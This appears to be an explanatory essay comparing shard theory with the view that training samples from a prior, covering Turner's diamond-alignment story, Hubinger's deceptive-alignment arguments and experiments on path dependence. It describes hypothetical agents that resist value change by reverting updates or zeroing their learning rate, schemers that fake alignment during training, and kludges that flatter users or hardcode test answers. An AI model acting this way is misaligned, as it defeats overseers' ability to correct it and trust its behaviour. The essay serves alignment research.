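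An agent that understands its own training could avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Turner calls such change value drift, and gave an example in the discussion of his essay on reward. An agent has repeatedly earned a reward of 1 for raspberries and has come to want them. It now faces a maze with a blueberry at the end, worth a reward of 100. If it understands its training, it can predict that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future and collect fewer raspberries. It wants raspberries, so it stays out of the maze.

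A large reward does not help, for the same reason that B learned slowly. The expected push towards the blueberry is p · (1 − p) · 99, where p is the chance that the agent goes for it. When p is 1%, the push is nearly 1, which is large, but if the agent can lower p to zero, the push is zero however much the blueberry is worth. This agent deliberately avoids the blueberry, whereas the Q-learner missed the better door by accident, but both lack the experience they would need to learn from the larger reward.

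A commenter objected that the abilities Turner gave his agent don't belong together. An agent that can predict how a reward would change it can presumably predict the reward too, and an agent that plans ahead would then seek it. The commenter bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, would take the blueberry. Others replied that such an agent plans according to what it has learned to value, which can differ from the reward. Turner added that long before anyone knew that the brain has reward circuitry, people noticed that each indulgence makes a vice harder to resist. In his view, an agent could likewise learn to avoid a blueberry without a detailed theory of its own training. He did not know when an agent would start to do this.

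The commenter is probably right about algorithms that search directly for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Turner's case is stronger for agents trained by policy gradients, which need not estimate future rewards when they act. In either case, the agent can protect its values only if it has enough control over its experience. Turner accepted that being forced into a rewarding experience would change an agent, so developers could still change its values by choosing what it tries or training it on someone else's experience.

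### A plan to make an AI care about diamonds

Turner used all these ideas in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a detailed hypothetical story in which developers train an AI that cares about diamonds. He chose diamonds to set aside the harder question of what humans value. In the story the AI kills everyone, but Turner still counts the training as a success because the AI makes a huge number of diamonds. He was not aiming for an AI that cares only about diamonds, which he thought would be extremely hard to build. He warned that many of the details would turn out to be wrong, and he expected advanced AI to come from language modelling sooner than from the kind of reinforcement learning he described.

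The developers begin with a very large network that has learned to predict images, text and other data. They train it to imitate people moving around in a simulation, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. By the time the network controls a robot and reinforcement learning starts, it should have a concept of a diamond and sometimes approach one. This deals with the exploration problem in advance, because the agent doesn't have to discover the rewarded behaviour by accident.

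The developers now reward the agent for going near a diamond and penalise it for approaching other things, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object. Turner imagined between 50 and 1,000 of these trials. The network already has the concept of a diamond, so the simplest change that fits all the trials is to add a rule like "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it", which is the beginning of a diamond shard.

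These trials have to come early, while the agent does not yet know that it is in training. It then approaches whatever it is inclined to approach, and the updates act on those inclinations. Later in training, an agent that cared about shiny objects might deliberately ignore the sapphire to keep the developers from changing what it cared about.

In the next stage, the agent chooses between lotteries. It receives a penalty for choosing two certain diamonds and a reward for choosing a 50% chance of five. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so the rewards favour computations that lead the agent to seek more diamonds over those that lead it to take a smaller, certain number.

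The agent then trains on a long curriculum of harder tasks, including chess games and real mazes, each ending with a diamond and a reward. The diamond shard gives the agent a reason to finish the tasks, and each reward strengthens the shard further. As the agent learns more about the world, it will develop more advanced concepts, some of them quite alien, that could replace the diamond concept in its decisions. Turner expects gradient starvation to prevent this, because decisions based on the diamond concept already earn the reward and so training would do little to strengthen a replacement. One commenter found this plausible but uncertain, and thought that the agent's own wish to keep the concept might be the only protection.

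The agent picks up other shards along the way, including a strong one for gaining power and weaker ones for reward and human approval. Turner expects the diamond shard to be the strongest because diamonds accompanied every reward. Eventually the agent understands its training well enough to predict how an update would change it, and it starts to guard its values. It tests updates on copies of itself, returns to an earlier version if it notices that it cares less about diamonds, and sometimes sets its learning rate to zero to cancel an update. Finally, the shards bargain and settle on one consistent set of goals, in which diamonds have the largest share.

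The plan therefore depends on the order in which the agent learns things. If the agent worked out that it was in training before the developers had run the trials with sapphires and chairs, it could fake its choices. If a long run of tasks without diamonds came first, starvation would protect the values those tasks had rewarded. Once the agent became able to resist drift, it would try to preserve whichever values guided its behavior at that point. Turner listed the formation of the diamond concept and the diamond shard among his open questions, but pointed out that both form early, when researchers could still inspect the network to check.

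### Objections to the diamond plan

One commenter identified path dependence as the plan's main tool and questioned whether large networks have enough of it. In a larger network, each update changes the weights less. If the weights barely move during training, an example pushes the network in nearly the same direction whether it comes early or late, so the order should matter little. The commenter acknowledged that developers usually train larger networks on more data, which might restore path dependence. But in Turner's story, the network needs relatively little data after pretraining, so training might have to use larger steps instead.

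This objection is stronger against starvation than against the loop between behaviour and data. In the example with lines A and B, the model has only two adjustable scores and learns slowly about B because it rarely tries B. A larger network would not change that. Turner also gave a reason to doubt that the directions of learning stay fixed. In a footnote to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, he wrote that networks seem to adapt to their task as they train, and so learn more quickly to do things similar to what they can already do.

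The same commenter saw no reason why a single step of gradient descent would build up the successful shard and neglect the others, since each step strengthens every input that would have helped. Very large networks might generalise well because they give weight to many hypotheses at once, as a Bayesian reasoner does. The commenter did suggest, only as a possibility, that a successful shard could outgrow the others by taking over parts of weaker circuits nearby. It might then gain more connections, receive more of each update, and take over still more.

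The commenter's broader worry was that the plan sounded too good to be true, because it requires gradient descent to fall short of ideal Bayesian learning in exactly the ways alignment needs. Turner replied that sounding too good to be true does not make a plan fail. He added that effective learning algorithms may well have helpful properties, since some humans have those properties because of how they learn. This answers the suspicion, but an analogy with humans cannot settle the commenter's technical question of whether very large networks have the right kind of path dependence.

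Another commenter argued that imperfect rewards would undo the early lead. Human judges make systematic mistakes, so some simple rule will predict the rewards slightly better than "approach diamonds" does. The commenter expected a shard's weight to grow exponentially with the amount of reward information it predicts correctly. If a competing shard's weight doubled with each reward that it predicted and the diamond shard missed, ten such rewards would erase a 1,000-to-1 lead for the diamond shard. Turner expected a few mistaken rewards to weaken the diamond shard only slightly. The commenter later said that the argument did not depend on exponential growth, but the growth rate still matters because an early lead lasts much longer against a competing shard that gains weight steadily than against one whose weight keeps doubling.

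In October 2022 another critic argued in a separate reply to the plan that training focused on diamonds would produce a robot too unintelligent to matter, while training that demanded real thinking would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the diamond-related goals could easily be about glitter, a particular cut, or being close to diamonds. Once the agent began to reflect on its goals, the critic added, the result would depend heavily on how it resolved conflicts between them. The critic gave the example of a person who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The love of mockery is much stronger than the unease, but the person may not keep it after reflection.

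Turner answered that his curriculum does require thinking, since it includes chess and difficult mazes. He also expected reinforcement learning to exceed human performance by recombining skills the network had learned from people, much as simple statistical formulas often outperform the experts who chose their factors. He did not mind if the agent acquired other goals, as long as it also cared about diamonds. He argued that an agent motivated mainly by diamonds would, on reflection, reject any new set of goals it expected to lead to fewer diamonds. But he agreed that the process looked sensitive and needed much more work, perhaps a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

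Turner's argument about reflection assumes that diamonds motivate the agent while it reflects. Another commenter doubted this, suggesting that the shards most closely tied to planning, such as those for gaining power or doing science, might control reflection because they are part of the machinery that does it. The commenter compared the other shards to an urge to eat ice cream whenever one sees it. People with that urge don't conclude that eating ice cream is a fundamental moral good, and they often plan around the urge. A diamond shard could form first, persist through all of training and still end up as a similar urge.

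## The rival account, in which training draws from a prior over solutions

Turner's diamond plan works only if the agent learns things in the right order. On the main rival account, the order doesn't affect the final agent, because training in effect uses a prior fixed in advance to pick among the networks that fit the data.

Gradient descent changes a single network in small steps, so it does not literally draw from a prior over solutions. Defenders of the account can accept this because they hold that a large network has so many weights that training can reach almost any good solution from almost any starting point. Knowing which steps training took would then add little to a prediction based on the prior.

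### Three goals that earn full reward

Let f be a complete description of what a network does, let P(f) be its prior probability, and let S be the training data. The probability that training produces f is

P(f | S) = P(f) / (sum of P(g) over every g that fits S), if f fits S

P(f | S) = 0, if f does not fit S

Suppose a video game rewards an agent for touching a gold coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. At least three goals would earn the agent full reward. It might want to reach the right-hand end (prior probability 6%), to touch the coin (3%) or to touch anything yellow (1%). The other 90% of the prior belongs to networks that play badly, which the data rule out. The three goals have a combined prior probability of 10%, so the agent ends up wanting the right-hand end with probability 0.06/0.10 = 60%, the coin with probability 30% and yellow things with probability 10%.

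Now the developers add some levels with the coin in other places. An agent that only wants to reach the right-hand end fails these, so the probability of that goal drops to zero. The remaining goals add up to 4%, which gives the coin 75% and yellow things 25%. If the new levels come at the end of training, the probabilities are 60% for the right-hand end, 30% for the coin and 10% for yellow things until then. If the new levels come first, the probabilities reach 0%, 75% and 25% early on, and the ordinary levels don't change them. The final result is the same because the formula only takes into account whether a goal fits each level, which doesn't depend on the order of the levels.

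On the history account, the two orders could produce different agents. After thousands of ordinary levels, the agent might have a strong shard for running right. When the coin starts to move, training could add an exception for levels where the coin is visible elsewhere and leave the shard in place. That agent would play every training level correctly but still run right in a level with no coin.

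Separate runs can also differ under the prior account. In the example, about one run in four produces an agent that wants yellow things. Chance sensitivity, a difference between runs that share everything but the random seed, is therefore compatible with both accounts. It would be strong evidence against the prior account if changing only the order of training changed the proportion of runs that produce each kind of agent.

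The calculation also takes S as given, but a reinforcement learning agent helps to produce its own S. The agent that never opened the right-hand door has no data about the reward behind it. The formula would correctly describe what that agent should conclude from its data, but the agent's history determined which data it had. So for agents that act, the prior account removes the effect of order only when a different order would have produced the same data.

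### A test on image classifiers

The best-known evidence for the prior account comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual form of gradient descent, and it computes each step from a small random batch of the data. The researchers compared the probability that SGD arrives at a function with the probability of getting the same function by repeatedly setting a network's weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. Random sampling doesn't follow a path through training, so close agreement between the two probabilities would suggest that the path SGD takes has little effect on which function it finds.

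In the main experiment, the researchers trained a network to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They repeated the training a million times from different random starting weights, stopping each run once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They counted two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 further images. Random sampling would almost never produce a network that fits 10,000 images, so they estimated the probability of each function under random sampling using a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of a network with infinitely wide layers.

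There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label 100 images as odd or even. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and random sampling, and the two probabilities for each labelling usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Both methods found 913 of the same labellings, which covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the new images on average, and the random samples 1.61%.

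Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement, though sometimes looser, for networks that classified clothing, film reviews and radar data about the upper atmosphere, and for several variants of SGD. Training settings had smaller effects. In one digit experiment, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 images increased the average error from 1.1% to 2.7%, and then quadrupling the step size reduced it to 2.1%.

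The agreement weakened when the researchers gave 20% of the training images random labels. The labellings that both methods found still covered 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the trained networks, which also made more than twice as many errors. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the prior. When the labels are correct, a few functions are so much more probable than the others that the details of training can hardly change which one the network learns. Those details matter more when some labels are corrupted, because the probabilities are closer together.

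This makes it harder to draw conclusions about values from results on digits. If one of the goals that earn full reward has a far higher prior probability than the others, the route training takes probably matters little. If several have similar probabilities, as in the coin example, random sampling may match training poorly, and the experiment with random labels is the better guide.

This account also has theoretical support, which relies on an idealisation. SGD's steps are noisy because it computes each one from a random batch. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that if this noise were equally strong in every direction and stayed the same throughout training, SGD would follow a random process that, at the right noise level, samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that the formula describes. Real SGD noise is stronger in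 some directions than in others. Mingard and colleagues add that the process might take far too long to settle. They prefer a comparison with evolution, where a search tends to find common structures first, long before it has explored everything.

In later work, Mingard presented evidence that the prior itself favours simple functions. Joe Carlsmith uses this evidence in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will fake good values in training, though he says he has not looked into the evidence in depth. The link between the prior and simplicity rests on a result called the Levin bound. Roughly, if some functions are much more likely than others when the weights are random, the probability of a function falls exponentially with its complexity.

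All this evidence comes from supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with fixed answers, so its behaviour does not affect the data it learns from. The comparisons also varied architectures, optimisers and settings rather than the order of the images. The 100 test images came from the same collection as the training images, whereas the dispute about values concerns unfamiliar situations. In the coin example, the agent that wants the right-hand end and the one that wants the coin would count as the same function on any test set drawn from ordinary levels.

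### Hubinger's two routes to deception

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger used both views to ask whether training would produce a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well only to get through training with its own goal intact. He compared it with an internally aligned model, which has the developers' goal built in, and a corrigibly aligned model, whose goal is to find out what the developers intend and then do it. He assumed that training is thorough enough for all three to behave perfectly during it, so the developers could not tell from behaviour in training which one they had.

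Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence included an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on the same data. Some copies performed alike on new tasks, while others performed completely differently. He cited the work of Mingard and colleagues as evidence for low path dependence, along with grokking, in which a small network learning arithmetic performs poorly for a long time and then settles on an exactly correct algorithm. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence. The BERT result is weaker evidence than he suggested, because runs would also differ if training drew from a prior that gave two solutions similar probabilities.

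In Hubinger's scenario for high path dependence, a model first picks up proxy goals, such as caring about gold coins. Training then improves both its goals and its understanding of the world. A rough proxy already works in most situations, so refining it soon brings little extra reward, and the model probably comes to understand its training before its goals are right. It then knows more about what the developers want than its goals lead it to act on. Gradient descent can close this gap by making the model care about gold coins over the long term. The model then has a reason to do whatever training rewards, because this lets it survive to collect coins later. Its performance no longer depends on what it wants, so training stops changing its goal, apart from the effects of regularisation such as weight decay.

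This has much in common with shard theory, since the final goal develops from whatever accompanied reward early on. But Hubinger thought it unlikely that training would perfect a model's goals before the model understood its situation, and Turner's plan needs roughly that order. Developers use most of their computing power for pretraining, which mainly teaches a model about the world. Hubinger's pessimism applies to complicated goals, however. He allowed that a model could learn a simple one early, and valuing diamonds might be simple enough.

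If path dependence is low, the order of these events doesn't matter, and Hubinger asks which kind of model is simplest. He measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program for the network's algorithm. All three kinds of model need to understand the world and to plan, so he assumes that they differ only in their goals. An internally aligned model needs a full description of what the developers want. A corrigibly aligned model needs a correct way of locating that description. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including the simplest one. He also puts this as a counting argument, that many more goals would lead a model to deceive than would match the developers' intentions.

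A preference for fast computation would make deception less likely, because a deceptive model has to work out each time that behaving well serves its goal. Hubinger expected this preference to be too weak to prevent deception. He pointed to language models trained on translation, where the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new text. Developers who wanted capable models would therefore not want training to strongly favor models that use less computation.

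Hubinger reached the same conclusion for high and low path dependence, but the deceptive model's motives differ between the two cases. With high path dependence, the model wants a long-term version of something that mattered in its training, while with low path dependence its goal may have nothing to do with training. In Carlsmith's deliberately odd example of the second case, a model trained entirely on collecting gold coins should end up wanting to maximize hydrogen if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. He doubts this, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path that training takes. The two cases also call for different remedies. With high path dependence, developers could inspect a model's proxy goals early, before it has a reason to hide them, and correct them. With low path dependence, an early correction would last only if the training data ruled out the unwanted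 goal.

Hubinger presented these as simplified stories and expected real models to be messier. In the path-dependent story, the most important step is the one in which gradient descent makes a proxy goal long-term. That step rests on his judgement that the change is small and brings a large benefit.

### Broad training and imperfect proxies

The researcher who summarised shard theory in nine theses also raised an objection that does not depend on assumptions about simplicity. Reinforcement learning selects for agents that earn more reward. On a narrow set of tasks, many features accompany reward perfectly, so an agent can pursue any of them without losing reward. Fewer features accompany reward perfectly across a wider range of tasks. An agent that pursues an imperfect proxy then loses reward whenever pursuing it does not earn reward, so training should favour agents that aim at reward itself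 or at some representation of it.

In the coin example, a few levels with the coin in a new place eliminated the goal that had been the most likely. Adding yellow objects that earn nothing would eliminate another. With enough variety, an early attachment to the right-hand end should hurt performance, and training should remove it whatever the order of the levels.

Shard theorists such as Turner answer that training can strengthen only the thoughts an agent actually has. A commenter sympathetic to the theory compared a training update to differentiating a program that branches. The gradient reflects only what the program did on the branch it took, not what would have happened on the others. Another commenter replied that this assumes a weak learning algorithm. A more powerful one could use its own model of the world to choose which policies to try, instead of slightly adjusting the policy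 it has.

With policy gradient methods, the outcome again depends on how often the agent tries the better strategy, and broad training helps by giving it more varied situations to try it in.

Another weakness of the objection is that an agent can fix a bad proxy without replacing it. If running right fails when the coin is on the left, training might add a habit of running left in those levels. A large enough collection of such habits could earn nearly full reward even if nothing in it aimed at reward. Broad training is therefore stronger evidence against any single crude proxy than against a mixture of shards, each active where it works.

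### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, two AI safety researchers proposed the behavioral selection model, a framework that allows for such mixtures. It describes an AI in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. The model is a way to work out which patterns lead to actions that cause training to keep those patterns, so that they still have influence after deployment. For example, a pattern that makes a coding model pass its tests brings reward, which strengthens the pattern.

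Three kinds of motive do well by this standard. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or something close to it, such as reward. A schemer has a different long-term goal and seeks selection as a means to power. A kludge is a collection of motives that happen to lead to high reward in training, such as a tendency to flatter users and a habit of writing expected test answers straight into a program.

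Shards would fit most naturally into the last category, since a kludge does not need a single overall goal either. Shard theory adds an account of how the shards arise, but the behavioral selection model does not need one because it starts from the consequences of having a motive.

If all three kinds of motive are well enough adapted to training, they lead to the same behaviour there, including cheating wherever cheating is rewarded, so selection by behaviour cannot distinguish between them. The model therefore adds implicit priors, which make some patterns more likely than others before selection acts. It also lists path dependence as a further consideration. In the formula, selection determines which candidates fit, and the implicit priors determine the relative probabilities of those that do.

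This is a reasonable way to combine the two accounts, but it does not settle the dispute between them. When several motives earn equal reward, which one the agent ends up with depends entirely on the priors and the path of training, the parts that researchers understand least. The more successful training is at eliminating bad behaviour, the more often such ties will arise.

In 2026 one of the model's authors explained why the motives matter even if the behaviour is the same. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they appeared, perhaps by manipulating people, whereas a kludge tuned to its training would be much less likely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently. The author also said the original presentation had underemphasised reflection, which might turn out to be the main cause of an AI's motives. After deployment, the author expected AI systems to influence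 one another's motives, as people do through culture. If so, neither the prior nor the reinforcement history would fix an agent's final values, although both would affect where its reflection started.

### Counting goals and measuring simplicity

The prior account makes no predictions about values until someone specifies what the prior favours. Hubinger said it favours simplicity, and supported this with a count of the goals that would lead to deception. Many shard theorists distrust both arguments. The commenter who compared updates to a branching program thought simplicity arguments generally fail to predict anything specific about neural networks, especially in reinforcement learning.

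Pope objected in more detail in a 2024 essay with Nora Belrose, which argued that the same kind of counting would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, so picking one evenly at random would almost always produce a network that fails on new data. Real networks usually succeed, so Belrose and Pope concluded that a count of possible goals is no evidence that a model will scheme.

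In the digit experiment, more than half of all the ways to label 100 images have between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10^25 has three or fewer. The trained networks averaged about two errors, whereas counting every labelling equally would have led to a prediction of about 50.

Hubinger replied that this is the wrong thing to count. Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same function, and a simple function usually has many more of them than a complicated one. Counting weight settings, or programs, therefore predicts that networks will generalise well, and he thinks it still favours deception. The work of Mingard and colleagues supports the prediction about generalisation, since randomly sampled weights that fit the data did generalise well, but it does not support the claim about deception. Nobody has measured what share of weight settings produces schemers,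 and listing the goals a schemer might have does not measure it either.

Pope's position is unusual because he doubts both these simplicity arguments and the idea that deep learning depends much on order. These doubts are consistent, since training could draw from a stable prior that favours something other than short programs, or that favours short programs without favouring schemers. Evidence against Hubinger's simplicity argument is therefore not necessarily evidence for path dependence.

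Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "simple" that these arguments tend to conflate. Hubinger's measure, the length of a program, depends on the choice of programming language. Another measure is the number of weights a network uses to run an algorithm. Some people also call a hypothesis simple because it has a high prior probability. Under that definition, the claim that training favours simple solutions is true by definition and useless for prediction.

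Carlsmith then estimates how many weights a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it. A simpler goal can therefore save only on the weights needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. If the model had 2^50 concepts, it could give each one a 50-bit label. At one weight per bit, pointing to a typical goal would then take at most about 50 more weights than pointing to the simplest one.

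The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing for expecting training to favour simplicity is that simplicity frees weights for other uses. If that is the reason, freeing fifty weights out of a trillion is negligible, but on the prior account the difference could matter a great deal. If each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, as the Levin bound loosely suggests, a 50-bit difference makes the simpler goal about 10^15 times as likely. Hubinger similarly thought that a 10-bit disadvantage for aligned models, a factor of about 1,000, might be manageable, but that 10,000 bits could require a fundamentally different way of training. He did not know which was closer to the truth.

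The prior can also depend on history. Carlsmith considers the possibility that concepts important in training become easier for a model to turn into goals. That would explain why an agent trained on gold coins would be more likely to want coins than hydrogen, but it would also mean that earlier training had changed which goals were simple. Pretraining similarly shapes the prior when developers treat a pretrained language model as the source of the prior for later reinforcement learning. The two accounts then partly agree, because later training draws from probabilities that earlier training produced.

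## Which experiments could tell the two accounts apart

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles to the right-hand end, often ignoring the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal.

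Both accounts can easily explain this result. Shard theorists can point out that running right came before every reward. Defenders of the prior account can reply that wanting the right-hand end fits the training levels and may have a higher prior probability than wanting the coin. Both sides also accept that when many possible models fit the data, the inductive biases of the training process (whatever inclines it towards some solutions over others) determine how the model behaves on new data. Quintin Pope stated this principle in *QAPR 4 inductive biases*, a 2022 roundup of research papers. The two sides disagree about whether anyone could write those biases down before training starts, without following the route training takes.

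Adding levels with the coin in other places doesn't separate the accounts either, because both then predict fewer agents that ignore the coin. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter has to keep the levels the same and vary when the agent plays them.

### Chance, order and early intervention

People use "path dependence" to mean at least three things. Chance sensitivity is a difference in the final agent caused by the random seed, which usually sets the network's starting weights and the shuffling of the data, and in reinforcement learning also affects which actions the agent tries. An order effect is a difference caused by giving the agent the same tasks and rewards in a different order. An early-intervention effect is a lasting difference caused by changing early training or rewards while keeping later training the same.

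Hebbar and Hubinger guessed that chance sensitivity and early-intervention effects rise and fall together. That guess conflicts with shard theory, because theses 6 and 7 can both hold only if order and early-intervention effects are large while chance sensitivity is small.

Suppose developers compare two curricula and check whether each finished agent wants the coin. 90% of agents want it under one curriculum and 10% under the other. Half of all the agents then want the coin, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance within each curriculum is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The choice of curriculum accounts for the remaining 0.16, or 64% of the total. Developers who pick the right curriculum will usually get the agent they intended. If the figures were 55% and 45%, the curriculum would account for only 1% of the variance and the seed for the other 99%.

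The effects also have to follow rules that let developers predict which curriculum leads to which goal. If a curriculum reliably produced agents that strongly valued yellow objects, for reasons nobody could have guessed, that would support thesis 6 but would help developers only if they had already tried that curriculum.

Even if chance strongly affects which values agents acquire, the weaker claim that each agent's own history fixes its values could still be true, because agents with the same schedule can have different histories. To test this, an experimenter could record everything one agent did and every reward it received, then train several networks with different starting weights on that record. If all of them acquired the first agent's goal, the history would explain why the original runs differed. If their goals still varied, the starting weights would be the more likely cause.

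An order effect also differs from the effect of shuffling, for a mathematical reason. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of a network's error on two batches of data, A and B, and let H_A and H_B be the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how those gradients change as the weights move. Taking one small step on each batch leaves the weights in slightly different places depending on the order:

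θ(A then B) − θ(B then A) ≈ α² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The effect of swapping two neighbouring batches scales with the square of the step size α, which is small, so one swap hardly matters. But moving 100 batches of A from before 100 batches of B to after them takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 such swaps, and their effects can add up. Two random shuffles differ by swaps in both directions, whose effects mostly cancel. Shuffling can therefore have little effect on a network even when a curriculum has a large one.

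### How much the random seed changes

The best-known evidence of sensitivity to chance is the BERT experiment that Hubinger cited. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the model to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and training examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final classification layer. Their accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8% on ordinary test questions, but from 0% to 66.2% on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

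A copy that treats two sentences with the same words as equivalent will get the swapped sentences wrong. That shortcut usually works in training, as running right does in CoinRun. The prior account allows for this variation between copies, but the variation fits poorly with thesis 7, because developers who repeated the same fine-tuning could not have known which kind of model they would get.

The variation in frequencies between modular-addition networks is more harmless. Such a network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. A frequency is the number of times the sequence of numbers winds around the circle. On a clock with 113 hours, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answers about 0.998, so the network combines several frequencies that each have different closest wrong answers. Of four small transformers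 that differed only in their seeds, three had four main frequencies and the other had three, while the model they were meant to reproduce had five. Each training step used the whole dataset, so the order of the examples could not have caused the difference.

When the number of hours is prime, as 113 is, renumbering the hours can turn any frequency into any other. No frequency suits the task better than another, so chance determines which ones a network uses. But networks that use different frequencies can all get every sum right, so comparing their internal workings would show a strong effect of chance, while comparing their answers would show none. This makes a difference in frequencies a poor model for a difference in values, because a difference in values changes what an agent does.

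*Same features, different encodings* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi, Stapleton and others) found a similar split between what a network computes and how it computes it. The researchers trained networks on modular addition, handwritten digits and a physics problem so that performance on new data improved either steadily alongside training performance or only after a long delay, as in grokking. Both courses of learning led to the same features, but one could encode them up to ten times more efficiently than the other. On these simple tasks, then, the course of learning affected how the networks encoded features more than which features they learned.

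The pretraining of language models also looks fairly stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci, Müller-Eberstein and co-authors, 2025) studied 50 training runs of models with between 14 million and 410 million weights, ten runs at each of five sizes. The seed determined both the starting weights and the order of the data. Training followed a highly consistent course across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. Induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, also form suddenly at around the same point in training in models of many sizes and designs. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, cited this regularity as evidence against path dependence.

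Agreement between runs can also disappear and return. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much the probabilities assigned to each next word or word fragment differed between models trained with different seeds. The models started with nearly uniform predictions, quickly became more alike, and then quickly diverged. The larger models slowly converged again, faster as size increased, but the smaller ones never did. Frequent words and function words such as "the" converged more reliably than rare words and content words. This gives some reason to expect that chance affects larger models less, but an experimenter who compared runs only while they were diverging would overestimate how much the final models differ.

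Fine-tuning results vary more with the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports results for five seeds on standard language tasks. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, accuracy had a standard deviation of about four percentage points (a variance of 18.22).

The most useful recent example is *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), in which researchers fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. They repeated one version of the training with three random seeds, and accuracy varied more between these runs than it did in response to any change they tested in the data or the method. The model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 3% of questions in one run and 41% in another. Yet in all three runs it did all its reasoning in Greek, at about the same length. Shard theorists need values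 to stay the same across seeds, as the language did, rather than vary as accuracy did. But three runs are few, and every training example shows which language to use, whereas a goal may be visible only when it conflicts with another.

### One hundred steps with a penalty

The clearest small demonstration of an early-intervention effect comes from the comments on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. One commenter was willing to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, arguing that the replicability of training is already strong evidence against it. Another disagreed and described an experiment on a website where visitors can train a small network.

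The network had two layers, each 500 neurons wide, and learned to separate two classes of points. The commenter trained it with and without an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of every weight to the error and so pushes many weights towards zero. The two settings produced different boundaries between the classes. The commenter then applied the penalty for about 100 steps and switched it off. The network kept the resulting boundary for at least 5,000 more steps, although training without the penalty from the start produced a different one. The commenter thought path independence should be easiest to find in this setting, with simple data, a very wide network and exact gradients.

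The same commenter argued that replicability is irrelevant. Even if random starting weights led to the same kind of solution in all but one run in 10^15, a simple intervention could still produce the rare outcome. Picking out one case in 10^15 takes about 50 bits of information, since 2^50 is roughly 10^15, and the commenter thought a brief penalty could easily supply that much.

A sceptic in the thread agreed that an intervention could probably do this but would not call it path dependence, arguing that the path would still make almost no difference across the runs a training process would normally produce. Someone else cited the BERT experiment and suggested that path dependence is low for a network's overall error but moderate to high for particular behaviours and internal representations.

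Most of this dispute disappears once we distinguish sensitivity to chance from the effects of early intervention. The sceptic was denying that chance matters, while the commenter with the penalty was demonstrating that early intervention does. Both could be right about the same network, and shard theorists should hope they are.

The demonstration is still weak evidence about values. Once the network separates the points well, its error is small, so training barely moves the boundary. The boundary might therefore still be changing, but too slowly to notice, as with the starved label detector. Training after the first 100 steps also used no weight decay, which another commenter considered an important part of the inductive bias of large systems. And the intervention changed a penalty on the weights, whereas shard theory is about changes in experience and reward.

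Hebbar and Hubinger described a pattern that would help distinguish a permanent change from one that fades slowly. If a network has two stable solutions, a small push towards the other solution fades almost completely, while a large enough push moves the network there permanently. An experimenter could apply the penalty for 10, 30, 100 or 300 steps and then train for hundreds of thousands more. If the final result jumped sharply once the penalty reached a certain length, that would point to two solutions. An effect that grew smoothly with the length of the penalty and kept shrinking during later training would suggest the network was slow to recover.

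A commenter also cited ossification, in which pretraining leaves a language model less able to adapt to later data than one trained from scratch. This is an effect of early training in a much larger system, but like primacy bias, it limits learning and does not necessarily preserve any particular goal.

### Whether the architecture matters

Modular addition also provides a small counterexample to the architecture half of thesis 6. A one-layer transformer uses three to five main frequencies, but a simpler two-layer network with about as many weights can use up to 50. The researcher who set out the nine theses took this to suggest that architecture strongly affects how networks work, and so how they generalise. He or she was unsure what it implied for large networks, because different architectures often reach similar abilities at similar sizes.

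In 2025, researchers tested how much of a network's inductive bias comes from its architecture and how much from its initial weights. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks to find starting weights from which it can learn a new task quickly. In earlier work, a network with meta-learned weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary random weights needed about 20,000. The 2025 experiment covered 430 models of four common architectures on three kinds of task. Meta-learning greatly reduced the differences in performance between architectures, and sometimes removed them.

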